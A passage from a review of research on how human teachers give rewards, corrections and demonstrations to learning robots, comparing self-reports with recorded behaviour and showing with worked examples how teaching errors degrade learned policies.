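The scores for actual driving in this table are hypothetical, and asking another 10,000 people the same questions would not show which row is correct. Which row is correct matters to an engineer who records a driver and then makes the car 0.1 calmer than the recording. That car would suit drivers in the first row. For drivers in the second row, it would score 0.50 when they wanted 0.38. For drivers in the third, it would score 0.28 and might seem annoyingly slow.

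The survey's answers about what people want are also uncertain, because most people have little experience of riding in a self-driving car and are partly guessing how it would feel. Among those who said they trusted AI or self-driving cars, the driving they described as their own did not differ significantly from the driving they wanted. Craig and Nojoumian conclude that these people want a car that drives as they do. As with the sliders, the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that the two are the same, and a real difference is easier to miss in a smaller subgroup.

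To check how people describe their driving, researchers have to observe the same people on the road. In *Self-Perception Versus Objective Driving Behavior*, Haselberger, Schick and Müller (2024) had 62 German drivers fill in a questionnaire about their driving style and then drive a car fitted with sensors on real roads. The questionnaire scores had modest but statistically significant correlations with the sensor data, mostly with acceleration and jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes). The finer details of how people steered through bends varied greatly between drivers.

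A questionnaire can therefore give a rough idea of whether someone drives smoothly or abruptly, but it is a poor substitute for a recording if the car has to reproduce the path a person takes around a bend. A recording shows how someone drives but not how they want to be driven, so a car trained only on recordings would learn the wrong style for anyone who wants a calmer ride than their own driving.

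### Improving without noticing

In the feedback and driving experiments, people described behaviour that was fairly stable, or that the researchers at least treated as stable. But people who operate robots get better with practice, and they may not judge their own progress well.

Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, studied people who steered a robot arm by pointing a finger at a webcam. Participants had to guide the arm's hand to four points on a table, tracing a diamond. The researchers had programmed the arm to drift in one direction, so participants had to learn to compensate.

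They also built a version of the robot that taught people about the drift. They first recorded 12 people learning to control the arm without help, and used the recordings to train a network to predict how a person's understanding of the arm changes with experience. The robot used these predictions to plan its teaching. Each movement of the arm was an equal blend of the person's command and the robot's own. Early on, the robot exaggerated the drift, which made it easier for the person to notice and correct.

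Ten other people tried the arm both with and without this teaching. The direction of the drift changed between the two conditions so that what they learned in one would not carry over to the other. In each condition they made three attempts of about a minute. Their commands were significantly closer to the best possible ones when the robot taught them (p = .001).

The participants' own answers showed no such difference. Afterwards, they rated statements such as "it was easy to control the robot to do the task". Their ratings of their performance (p = .689) and of how well they understood the arm (p = .299) did not differ significantly with and without teaching. Tian and colleagues were surprised and suggest that people spent too little time with each version to notice the difference.

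There are other possible explanations. The researchers judged people by their commands, but people saw the arm's movement. Because the robot exaggerated the drift, a person could give better commands, still see the arm leave the path, and reasonably conclude that things were not going especially well. The statement about ease also concerned how she felt by the end, not whether she had improved, and someone can improve a lot at a task that still feels hard.

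Ten people are also too few to show that nobody noticed. The study could have missed a modest effect here, as it could have with the correlations for accuracy and delay. It does show that a clear difference in people's commands did not produce an equally clear difference in their answers.

When a team is deciding whether an operator has practised enough to start recording demonstrations for a robot to learn from, it makes sense to check her commands as well as ask her. She may feel no more confident than an hour ago but already be giving much better commands. The team could also show her unlabelled recordings of her commands from an early and a late attempt and ask which is better. If she chose correctly, it would suggest she can recognise good control but hadn't noticed her own improvement while steering.

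## How do real teachers behave while a robot is learning?

Every algorithm that learns from a person contains a model of how people teach. People often describe their own teaching inaccurately, so it is better to test this model by recording them while they teach than by asking them. The recordings show that people use rewards to suggest what a robot should do next, tend to take over when it has stopped making progress, and supervise a capable robot more strictly than a poor one. Their teaching also depends on whether they think the robot is learning, which they can misjudge.

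### Rewards that point to the next action

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move between a shelf, a table and an oven, pick up ingredients and utensils, and use them. People could teach it only by sending a reward between −1 and 1, not by giving commands. They could send a reward at any moment by dragging the mouse up or down. They taught for as long as they liked and earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the cake Sophie could make by itself afterward. All but one taught it the task.

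Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that stores an estimate Q(s, a) of how good each action is in each state and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward, s′ is the state that follows, the maximum is over the actions available in s′, and α (0.3 for Sophie) sets how far each step shifts the estimate. The reward counts toward the action Sophie has just taken. Suppose every estimate is zero and Sophie has just put down the eggs. If the teacher sends +1 to mean that Sophie should pick up the bowl next, the estimate for putting down the eggs rises to 0.3, but the estimate for picking up the bowl stays at zero.

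The researchers let people attach a reward to an object by clicking on it, to find out what they meant by their rewards. The algorithm ignored which object they clicked. The instructions described every reward as feedback, but for eight people, fewer than half of these object rewards were for the object Sophie had last used. Fifteen of the 18 participants rewarded the bowl or tray when it was empty on the shelf in front of Sophie. Thomaz and colleagues interpret this as guidance, because an empty bowl on the shelf isn't progress towards a cake. Many participants said in interviews that they had been pointing out which object to use next, so their accounts broadly agreed with the log. Others said they hadn't understood how object rewards affected Sophie, and some of their clicks may have been attempts to find out.

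People also praised more than they criticised. On average, 69.8% of rewards were positive, and most people favoured praise even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie behaved correctly. Some participants believed Sophie would learn better from praise. Others may have stopped criticising because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. The experiment can't separate these explanations, but either one would make the rewards a poor measure of how good each action was.

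The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although the researchers had expected it to fall as people got used to the game. By the third quarter, many people were giving about one reward per action or more. They said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even when Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also stopped using object rewards after correctly noticing that these had no special effect. A fixed feedback function can't represent either change. The rising rate also suits Q-learning poorly, because Q-learning benefits more from rewards that come early.

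### Taking over when progress stalls

Unlike many simulated teachers, the eight people whom Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded didn't simply take over whenever the robot chose a bad action. All were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks that involved picking up, placing or assembling objects. They watched the arm from two camera angles and could take over with a SpaceMouse, a knob that steers the gripper. People controlled the arm for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 steps in the 24 training runs.

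The researchers needed a way to judge how well things were going at each step, so they trained a separate reference policy for each task, along with its value function V*(s), which estimates the future reward from state s. The only reward in these tasks comes at the moment of success, so the value depends on how far away success is:

V*(s) ≈ γᵈ

where d is the number of steps the reference policy would still need. If γ were 0.99, a state 50 steps from success would have a value of 0.61, and a state 20 steps away would have a value of 0.82. If the value stops rising, the robot has stopped getting closer. A second function, Q*(s, a), gives the value of taking a particular action first.

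The researchers divided the Q* of the robot's action by the Q* of the best action. If people react to bad actions, this ratio should be worse when they intervene, but it was nearly the same whether or not they intervened. The researchers also measured progress as V*(sₜ) − V*(sₜ₋ₖ), the change in value over the last k steps. Progress was lower before takeovers than at other times for every participant and every task.

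Stalled progress still leaves most of the timing of takeovers unexplained. On held-out data, a rule that predicts a takeover when progress stalls caught 61% of takeovers, but only 17.5% of its predictions were right. A rule based on bad actions caught 45%, and 11.4% of its predictions were right, compared with 8.4% for random guesses. Bad actions therefore help predict when people take over, but less than stalled progress does.

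The participants' instructions may also have influenced the result. Teegavarapu and colleagues say that participants intervened when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress. If the researchers described the task to participants that way, the participants may partly have been following instructions.

### What people do once they have control

The same value functions can measure the quality of a correction. For each action, the researchers compared the number of steps to success after that action with the number after the best action:

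suboptimality = n(s, a) / n(s, a*)

A score of 1 is perfect, and a score of 2 means that success takes twice as long. People's actions averaged 3.16 during interventions and 1.91 in ordinary demonstrations, so even the demonstrations were far from optimal by this standard.

These averages probably shouldn't be taken literally. A short gripper movement can rarely triple the time to success if the reference policy takes over immediately afterwards, unless the gripper drops something. Some of the score may come from errors in the learned value functions, which are less reliable for movements the reference policy seldom makes. People also intervene when the robot is stuck in an awkward position, whereas demonstrations start from a normal one, so the two averages don't show that people steer worse when they intervene.

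The researchers also scored each intervention from start to finish. In 83% of them, people made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30% ended further from success than they began. Corrections were still somewhat better than what the robot would have done, with a higher value in 52% to 70% of cases, depending on the participant.

Teegavarapu and colleagues also conclude that people's corrections often followed a different solution from the one the robot eventually learned, such as grasping an object from the left instead of the right. They base this on two findings. In the states where people had intervened, the final policy's preferred actions had values at least as high as the person's, but people and the final policy succeeded about equally often, in roughly 70 to 80% of attempts.

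That is plausible, because a reward for success alone doesn't dictate the method. But the comparison of values doesn't prove it. Someone who used the same grasp as the robot but moved more slowly would also have lower values and could succeed just as often. Sorting the recorded grasps by type would be a more direct test.

*How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that people use different methods. The researchers collected demonstrations from 40 non-experts, who used a robot in a public space to add toppings to ice cream. People used several strategies. Their demonstrations were inefficient, partly because they made mistakes with the controls and partly because they were trying things out.

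### Stricter supervision for a capable robot

*Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot's record of success changes how people correct it. Each of the 60 participants stood beside a robot arm while it tried 64 times to put a coloured shape into the hole of the same colour. They could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they chose. The researchers told them that the robot was learning from their corrections and that its successes would earn them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a script, and everyone received the full bonus.

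Half of the participants supervised a robot that would have succeeded in 75% of trials without help, and the other half supervised one that would have succeeded in 25%. The researchers also varied how the arm moved. Predictable motion took a short, efficient path. Legible motion exaggerated the direction so that an observer could tell early where the arm was going, and illegible motion headed for the wrong holes first. Each of the six combinations had ten participants.

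The researchers expected people to trust the capable robot and let more of its mistakes through. The opposite happened:

| | Poor robot (25% success) | Capable robot (75% success) |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people didn't correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successes that people corrected unnecessarily | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Missed corrections per session | about 5 of 48 | about 0.4 of 16 |
| Unnecessary corrections per session | about 0.3 of 16 | about 5 of 48 |

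The counts in the last two rows are calculated from the percentages and the number of trials. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and step in as soon as it seems to go wrong, but give a poor robot the benefit of the doubt until it is clearly about to fail. Alternatively, people with the poor robot may have got tired, since they had three times as many failures to correct. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which counts against tiredness.

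The timing of the corrections fits the researchers' explanation. When the arm moved legibly, people corrected the capable robot with an average of 16% of its path still to go, compared with 4% for the poor robot. The figures were similar for predictable motion. This result is less certain than the timing tests suggest, because the researchers treated about 1,950 corrections from only 60 people as independent. The error rates in the table are more reliable because the researchers compared one rate per person. Legible motion didn't make people significantly better at judging which trials needed a correction.

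Some algorithms treat the absence of a correction as approval. By the rates in the table, about a quarter of the poor robot's uncorrected trials would have been failures, compared with about 1% of the capable robot's, which would make silence a much better sign of approval when the robot is good. Wang and colleagues advise the reverse because they report that failures made up 4.1% of the poor robot's uncorrected trials and 7.1% of the capable robot's. These figures are hard to reconcile with the rates of missed and unnecessary corrections in the same paper.

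The researchers later used a larger dataset from this set-up, with 120 people and 3,585 corrections, to study what prompts someone to step in (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026, *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*). They trained a network to predict the moment of each person's first correction from seven features of the robot's motion, such as whether it was heading straight for the goal. This network predicted corrections better than one that used only the path's efficiency, which a Boltzmann model of corrections would typically use.

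Removing the robot's distance from the goal improved the predictions. This is compatible with the finding that people intervene when progress stalls, because a robot can be far from its goal and approaching steadily, or close to it and stuck. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald also conclude that people take into account how the robot has been moving, not just its current state. Their comparison doesn't really test this, because both networks had access to the earlier part of the path. The value measurements by Teegavarapu and colleagues are more direct evidence.

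### What teachers offer without being asked

Some robots learn by asking people questions, such as which of two movements is better. A model of the human teacher then only has to describe how people answer. But people have their own ideas about what a learner needs, and those ideas may not fit the question.

For *Teaching is a Process*, published in August 2026, 34 people watched videos of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of learning. One robot had to clean up dirt without breaking any vases, and the other had to push a box of medication across a table to a patient. After each of the six videos, the researchers asked participants how they would help the robot learn, which produced 204 responses. *Teaching is a Process* sorts the suggested signals into evaluative feedback, corrective advice, demonstration, information sharing and withholding. Information sharing most resembles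 an oracle answering a factual question, except that participants volunteered the information. For example, one participant wanted to give the cleaning robot a map of the dirt and furniture.

Some suggestions were for changes to the robot or its surroundings, such as adding a sensor, fitting a better gripper or removing some of the vases. A robot that accepts only "good" and "bad" can't receive this kind of help.

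None of the participants taught a robot. The study records only what they said they would do, so it is open to the say-do gap too. *Teaching is a Process* defends this design by arguing that live experiments show only a "reactive mask", because teachers change their natural approach to compensate for a robot that misunderstands them. An interface can hide what people would prefer to do, but adapting to the learner is also part of teaching. Sophie's teachers planned to use object rewards and dropped the plan when it didn't work. A survey taken before the game would have recorded only the plan.

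An experiment with live teaching supports part of the survey's result. In *Unpacking Human Teachers' Intentions for Natural Interactive Task Learning*, Ramaraj, Ortiz and Mohan (2021) had ten people teach a simulated robot to build walls out of blocks. The participants knew that a researcher was playing the robot. The researcher followed fixed rules, such as replying that the robot didn't know an expression if the participant hadn't taught it.

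The participants gave 493 instructions. They named colours and shapes, showed several different walls so that the robot would learn the general concept, and gave counterexamples. They also tested the robot by asking it to describe or demonstrate something, and corrected what it had learned. So people do volunteer information when they teach, at least when they can speak freely to a learner that seems to understand them. Testing is especially hard to fit into a model in which the robot asks and the person answers.

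### Believing that a robot is learning when it isn't

Teachers adapt to what they think the learner has understood, but they can't see a robot's policy change, so they have to judge from its behaviour. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots and compares how often each robot actually updated its policy with how often it would have appeared to. A robot might never update, or it might update once after all the teaching, between attempts, or continuously.

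In several of the studies, the robot learned nothing during the interaction but behaved as if it were learning. In one, the robot's scripted gaze gave the impression that it was learning from a demonstration as it happened, and people adjusted their movements and timing in response. Some robots in the 20 studies combined continuous learning with slower methods, but Dallas and colleagues found none that learned purely by continuous updates. The robot with the scripted gaze came closest to giving the impression that it did.

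These beliefs can waste a teacher's effort, but they can also improve the teaching. In another study, a robot moved to a new position between demonstrations, which made it look as if it were learning from each one. People who taught this robot cared more about giving varied demonstrations, which are usually better training data, than people whose robot stayed still. Teachers can also wrongly assume that a robot isn't learning because its behaviour doesn't visibly change, and so repeat lessons it no longer needs.

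The review covers a small selection of the papers cited in the survey by Baraka and colleagues, and its evidence about what teachers believed is mostly inferred from how each robot displayed its learning. Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Can You See How I Learn?* by asking the 34 people in the video study to estimate how much of the task each robot had learned. Their estimates rose from video to video. They thought the cleaning robot was ahead at first and the arm was ahead later, which matched the robots' real progress. Participants could have guessed that later videos would show better performance, but they couldn't have worked out from that when one robot overtook the other.

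So people can judge progress fairly well when a robot is learning and its behaviour shows it. They are less accurate about what is going on inside the robot. In a smaller interview study with nine people, Hilpert and colleagues found that observers inferred aims the robot didn't have, such as reaching the exit as safely as possible when its reward didn't include safety. A teacher who believes the robot already aims to be safe may not teach it to be careful.

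### Is variation noise or structure?

Researchers disagree about what a robot should do with this variation. Some treat it as noise that the robot should average out or filter, while others treat it as a pattern that reveals something about the teacher or the task.

The case for filtering is strongest where the robot is hard to control. *ROVE* (2026), a method for humanoid robots, assumes that human interventions are a mixture of good and bad, because steering a humanoid remotely is difficult. When a person's hand slips on the controls, the mistake has no hidden intention behind it. But *OHP-RL* (2026) objects that recent methods which allow for flawed interventions copy them only partly, which weakens the effect of the corrections on what the robot learns.

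*Teaching is a Process* argues instead that variation is better understood as information about how the teacher pictures the robot's learning. There is some evidence that a robot can use such information. In the study of correction timing, knowing when a person stepped in improved early estimates of their goal based on where they grasped the arm and which way they first pushed. The benefit disappeared when the researchers included the latest corrections. Timing also didn't improve the estimate once it took into account where the person had let go of the arm.

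*Enabling Robots to Infer how End-Users Teach and Learn through Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) simulated a robot that tried to work out both the user's goal and their teaching strategy. Considering several possible strategies helped the robot learn, even when the simulated users often acted at random. Because the users were simulated, the result shows what a robot could gain if people taught in these ways, but not whether they do.

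The evidence from real teachers partly supports both views. Variation in teachers' behavior is structured to the extent that something predicts it, and the robot's competence clearly predicts which mistakes people miss. Stalled progress also predicts takeovers, but with so many false alarms that much of the timing could be noise or depend on something nobody has measured. Showing the same teacher the same recorded situation twice would be one way to find out. If she steps in at the same moment both times, the timing reflects a habit the robot could learn; otherwise, either chance played a part or her standard has changed.

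In the next version of their game, Thomaz and colleagues made the left mouse button give feedback and the right button give guidance, so Sophie does not have to infer which one the teacher means. This helps only if people use the buttons as intended. In the original game, most people used rewards for guidance even though the instructions were clear that rewards were feedback.

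## How do these gaps degrade the policy a robot learns?

Teaching errors do the most damage when they recur in the same situations, because more teaching then repeats them instead of averaging them out. In simulation, a teacher's random mistakes slow a robot's learning, but consistent leniency can prevent it. On real robots, people's labels and demonstrations can produce poor policies even when the teachers know the task well. Researchers have measured many of these effects separately, but the complete path from a teacher's mistaken belief about her own behaviour to a worse policy is still mostly inferred.

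### Random and systematic errors

Suppose a teacher labels a robot's moves as good or bad and gets 20% of the labels wrong at random. If she labels the same situation five times and the robot goes with the majority, it gets the wrong answer only when at least three of the five labels are wrong:

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

Repetition has cut the error from 20% to about 5.8%. It would not help if the teacher got the same 20% of situations wrong every time, perhaps because she approves of every sideways move near the ball. Her five labels for such a situation would all be wrong, and so would their majority vote. If she made the mistake most of the time but not always, repetition would increase the error in those situations, because the majority vote would be wrong more often than a single label.

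| Type of error | One label | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 20% of the time | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% |
| Always in the same 20% of situations | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| A habit that appears 60% of the time in some situations (error in those situations) | 60% | 68% | 75% |

The first two teachers are equally accurate, so an accuracy score can't tell them apart.

A robot rarely meets the same situation five times, but a policy trained on many similar situations can average out stray labels in much the same way. In *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016) replaced 30% of a simulated teacher's labels in a grid game with random ones. The learner needed more data but still matched the teacher's performance.

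A say-do gap tends to produce systematic errors. A teacher who notices that she pressed the wrong button can be more careful next time, but she has no reason to change a habit she doesn't know about. A team that relies on her account can also build the error into the algorithm. If she says she reacts instantly but takes 0.7 seconds, and the team sets the algorithm's delay to zero, the algorithm will match every press to a moment 0.7 seconds too late. She will probably give the same answer if the team asks her again.

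Some timing errors vary from one occasion to the next. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of a robot failing at manipulation tasks and marked when they would take over. Each operator watched every video five times. For both, more than half of the takeover times differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one operator 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Some of this variation may be due to learning, since the operators knew how each video ended after the first viewing. But random delays don't cancel out as random labelling errors do, because people seldom react before a mistake, so the average reaction is still late.

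### Labelling without being in control

DAgger asks the teacher to label states that the robot reached by itself. Each label is in effect a claim about what the teacher would have done there. Laskey and colleagues tested how accurate these claims are.

Ten students familiar with robotics taught a robot arm to push one object away from a cluster of four. Each began by giving 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then trained two policies. For one, they added 40 more demonstrations. For the other, they watched half-speed videos of 40 of the robot's own attempts and labeled them, using a mouse to indicate how the robot should have moved. The policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained partly on labels, although DAgger's error bounds suggest that labeling should work better.

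Five of the students later demonstrated the task again and then tried to reproduce their own controls in the labelling tool. The correlation between their labels and their actual movements was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. They understood the task and had just done it, but they were poor at specifying their own movements without feeling or seeing the result.

Laskey and colleagues point to a second possible cause. The half-trained robot often strayed into awkward positions, where the right move is harder to learn. In a separate simulation with a flawless teacher, this alone made labelling fail where demonstration succeeded. The robot strayed into a region where it had to move differently, and its simple policy could not fit both ways of moving. In the experiment with people, the policies trained on labels also made larger errors on data held back from training,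 but inconsistent labels and difficult positions would both have that effect. Researchers have measured the drop in success and the mismatch between labels and movements, but they don't know how much of the drop comes from the mismatch.

### Late feedback credited to the wrong action

Late feedback can turn correct judgements into wrong labels. Suppose a robot chooses well 70% of the time, each move is independent of the last, and the teacher judges every move perfectly but always one move late. A label is right only if two neighbouring moves are both good or both bad:

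0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58

So 42% of the labels are wrong, even though the teacher judged every move correctly. If the robot improves until it chooses well 90% of the time, only 18% of the labels are wrong. But a bad move now gets approval nine times out of ten, because the move before it was usually good, and these remaining mistakes are the ones the teacher needs to mark. In practice moves are not independent, which can make the errors more systematic. If the robot always follows a wrong turn with a recovery, the recovery always gets the disapproval meant for the wrong turn.

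When the teacher takes over instead of pressing a button, a delay shows the robot how to escape from trouble but not how to avoid it. Zhu and colleagues measured the effect on a simulated humanoid, using the same amount of expert data each time. HG-DAgger, the version of DAgger in which the teacher decides when to take over, earned an average reward of 4,165 with short delays, 3,714 with medium ones and 3,343 with long ones. This is good evidence that delay itself does harm, because the researchers could control it precisely, but the expert was simulated too.

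The researchers also had human experts supervise simulated driving. On a busy highway, the policy that HG-DAgger learned from these experts crashed or left the road in 85% of runs. The researchers' method, which takes lateness into account, reduced this to 34%. The improvement was smaller at a roundabout (from 36% to 24%) and at an intersection (from 45% to 40%). Part of the highway improvement came from extra recordings of unsupervised driving, which the method also learned from. Without them, its policy crashed or left the road in 50% of highway runs.

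The self-reports this method relies on turned out to be useful. After taking over, the experts chose which of four descriptions fitted the situation, from a minor mistake to a crash they could no longer prevent. When the researchers replaced these answers with the level of lateness they had asked the experts to aim for, the share of runs ending in a crash or off the road rose from 34% to 58%. The question was coarse and concerned something the experts had just seen, which is easier to report than a delay in seconds.

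Some algorithms treat a takeover as a sign that the robot's last action was a mistake. GAINS subtracts a point for the step just before a takeover. If the robot makes ten decisions a second and the person is one second late, the penalty falls about ten steps after the mistake. In tests on a real robot, an earlier method that uses takeovers this way did poorly at inserting a USB plug. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to late or inaccurate takeovers, since the operator's view could be blocked and the plug has to go in precisely. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not compare prompt takeovers with late ones.

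Rewarding corrections can also reinforce the mistakes that led to them. Teegavarapu and colleagues give the robot a bonus for the actions a person takes during an intervention. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the value of a reward spreads back to the steps before it. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the action that made the person step in would gain up to 0.99 in value, so the robot would learn to get into situations that need intervention. Their algorithm avoids this by valuing future states with a separate estimate that excludes the bonus.

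### Missing feedback and leniency

Huang and colleagues compared different departures from a perfect oracle in Taxi, a simple game in which the learner drives around a grid, picks up a passenger and drops them off. The learner combined Q-learning with TAMER, and a fully trained policy served as the oracle. The researchers changed one attribute of the oracle's feedback at a time and trained the learner five times for each setting, with 2,000 episodes per run.

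| Change to the oracle's feedback | Effect on learning |
|---|---|
| Less frequent | Slower |
| More delayed | Slower |
| Less accurate | Slower |
| More lenient | Worse results, and eventually no learning |
| More biased towards praise or criticism | Little effect, unless the oracle never criticised |

Inaccuracy and leniency differ in the same way as random and systematic errors. The accuracy setting is the probability that each signal agrees with the perfect oracle, so the mistakes are scattered and more training can overcome them. A lenient oracle, however, approves of the same second-rate moves every time. In the cup task, if a teacher approved of everything except the worst move, the robot would be unable to tell a direct path from a detour.

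Less frequent feedback gives the learner fewer signals, but those signals can still be right. Gaps in real teachers' feedback may do more harm if they always come at the same point in the task. A teacher who stops pressing buttons whenever the cup comes down gives the robot no help with the catch, and an algorithm that treats silence as approval would learn any mistakes the robot makes there. The Taxi simulation varied how often feedback came, so it doesn't measure the effect of always omitting feedback on the same part of the task.

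Huang and colleagues were surprised that bias mattered so little. They suspect the game is small enough, and the training long enough, for the learner to compensate. Bias had a more varied effect during the first 250 episodes, which matters because people rarely teach for so long. In the same researchers' cup experiment, participants gave feedback on only ten runs.

Together, the two experiments suggest that a team that asked teachers to describe themselves and adjusted the algorithm accordingly might correct for bias, which mattered least in Taxi, and miss leniency, which did the most damage there. People judged their own bias well in the cup task, but their settings for their own strictness showed no detectable match with the log, and most of them were more lenient than the oracle.

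This connection is an inference, because the self-knowledge results come from 22 people and a physical robot, while the learning results come from a program playing a different game. Strictness is hard to measure from a log, so people may know their own strictness better than the correlation suggests. Real teachers also differ from an oracle in several ways at once. Huang and colleagues expect the combined effect to be larger, but they did not test it.

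### Successful demonstrations that teach badly

A person who demonstrates a task can easily see whether she completed it, but not whether a robot can learn from how she did it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, first tested this with scripted demonstrations of grasping an object and inserting a peg, all of them successful. Policies trained on demonstrations that varied in path, contact angle or timing succeeded 70 percentage points less often on average than policies trained on consistent ones.

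They then recruited 20 people with no knowledge of robotics. Half practised with a headset that showed a corridor for the hand to follow, the right angle for gripping, and a bar that turned red if they moved too fast. The other half practised the same number of times without guidance. Everyone then gave 30 new unguided demonstrations of each task, and the researchers trained a separate policy on each person's set. On block manipulation, the guided group's policies succeeded 63 percentage points more often on a real robot. Two months later, without further practice, the guided group's policies still did 24 points better on an obstacle task and 39 points better on picking up fruit.

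All the demonstrations in the first stage of the human experiment also completed the task, so an untrained teacher who said hers had gone well would have been right by her own standard. The experiment measures the whole effect of training teachers on the robot's success, which most other studies don't measure. It doesn't show that people misjudged their teaching, because it compares policies with each other, not with self-reports.

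Variation among successful demonstrations also hurt these policies, because each had only 30 demonstrations to learn from. Such demonstrations, like those in the earlier example, contain no wrong answers, and with unlimited data a suitable network could learn several ways to do a task. Mixing methods can cause a similar problem with corrections. If a person corrects a left-side grasp as though the robot should be grasping from the right, a policy that imitates her strictly may combine parts of two incompatible plans.

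Teachers may also be consistent in a way the robot can't detect. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) points out that people controlling a robot hand rely on what their display shows. If the robot's sensors don't pick up the same cues, demonstrations that follow a clear rule for the operator can look erratic in the data the policy learns from. The display also affected how well the operators themselves performed. Novices succeeded in 441 of 600 trials with a view that emphasised only the thumb and index finger, compared with 320 when they saw the hand's real shape.

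Equipment can matter as much as the teacher. In *Hand2Robot* (2026), policies trained on ordinary users' demonstrations succeeded 86.7% of the time when the users had done the task with their own hands and software had converted their movements for the robot. The success rate was 45.6% with a SpaceMouse and 12.2% with a virtual-reality controller, and results with both devices depended heavily on who was using them. The comparison covers the whole process of collecting and converting data, so it can't isolate human error, but it shows that a poor policy may reflect an unfamiliar controller more than a poor understanding of the task.

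### Was the person trying to teach?

A robot can also make mistakes by misreading why a person acted as she did. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) compares two assumptions about demonstrations. A literal person just does the task well, while a pedagogic person chooses the demonstration from which the robot can learn the most about the goal.

Suppose a robot is learning whether it may walk on the grass, and a path over the grass is just as short as one along the pavement. A literal person who doesn't mind the grass is equally likely to take either path. A pedagogic person who doesn't mind it would take the grass, to show that it is allowed. Now suppose the robot starts out undecided and sees someone on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should conclude with a probability of two thirds that the grass is off limits. If it assumes the person is pedagogic,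 it should be certain, because a teacher who allowed the grass would have used it. That conclusion is much too strong if the person was just walking.

Milli and Dragan proved that it is safer to take a teacher literally than to see teaching where there is none. Let H₀ and H₁ be the literal and pedagogic person, R₀ and R₁ the robots that assume each of them, and U how well a pair does together. Then

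U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The first inequality holds because R₁ is by definition the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because a pedagogic person, by definition, does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because R₀ is the best response to a literal person. Therefore, no other pair does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person.

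They tested this on demonstrations from 60 people in the experiment with coloured tiles. Some were just doing the task, and others were showing it to a learner. Each of three colours could be safe or dangerous, which gave eight possible rewards, and the robot had to work out the true one. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were.

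Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal one when people were trying to teach. The difference was not statistically significant, so it doesn't prove that the literal robot is better for such people, but the pedagogic robot had no detectable advantage in the situation it was designed for. It did better than the literal robot with simulated people who behaved exactly according to its model.

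The pedagogic model, which describes how a teacher behaves, was the better fit for only 70% of the people who were supposed to be teaching, while the literal model was the better fit for 90% of those who were just doing the task. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group with this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90% and the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since at 90% the pedagogic robot would still have been ahead of the literal one. Real people must have departed from the pedagogic model in other ways that reduced the robot's accuracy more.

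The experiment compares what people were asked to do with what they did. It did not collect people's own descriptions of their teaching, but such self-reports could cause the same trouble. A teacher might sincerely say that she chose every demonstration to be informative when she did so only some of the time. A robot that relied on her report would draw unwarranted conclusions from the other demonstrations.

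### When a better prediction leads to a worse inference

Giving the robot a more accurate human model does not always help it infer the reward. A mixture of the literal and pedagogic models predicted people's actions far better than either one alone, but the robot's guesses about the reward did not improve when it used the mixture. Milli and Dragan show with a small example that a better predictor of behaviour can even make the robot worse at inferring goals.

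Suppose users of a robot arm want either speed or smoothness and can demonstrate movement A, B or C. In nine recordings, the users who wanted speed showed A twice and B once, and those who wanted smoothness showed B twice and C four times. Model 1 matches these frequencies exactly. Model 2 wrongly predicts that users who want smoothness will show B twice as often as C.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
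| Chance of B from a user who wants speed | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Chance of B from a user who wants smoothness | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Robot's belief in smoothness after seeing B | 50% | 67% |
| Probability given to all nine true goals together | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Model 1 makes the nine recordings four times as probable as Model 2, so it is clearly the better predictor. With either model, the robot can identify the goal with certainty from A or C. But after seeing B, the robot is undecided under Model 1, while under Model 2 it favours smoothness, which was the correct goal in two of the three cases.

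Model 2 does better here because two errors cancel out. The robot starts by treating the goals as equally likely, although smoothness was twice as common in the recordings. If the robot started with the right probabilities, Model 1 would do better. In other cases, an imperfect model can predict better by capturing details unrelated to the goal. A team that chooses a human model by how well it predicts button presses should therefore also check whether the robot infers the right goal with it.

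### How wrong can a human model be?

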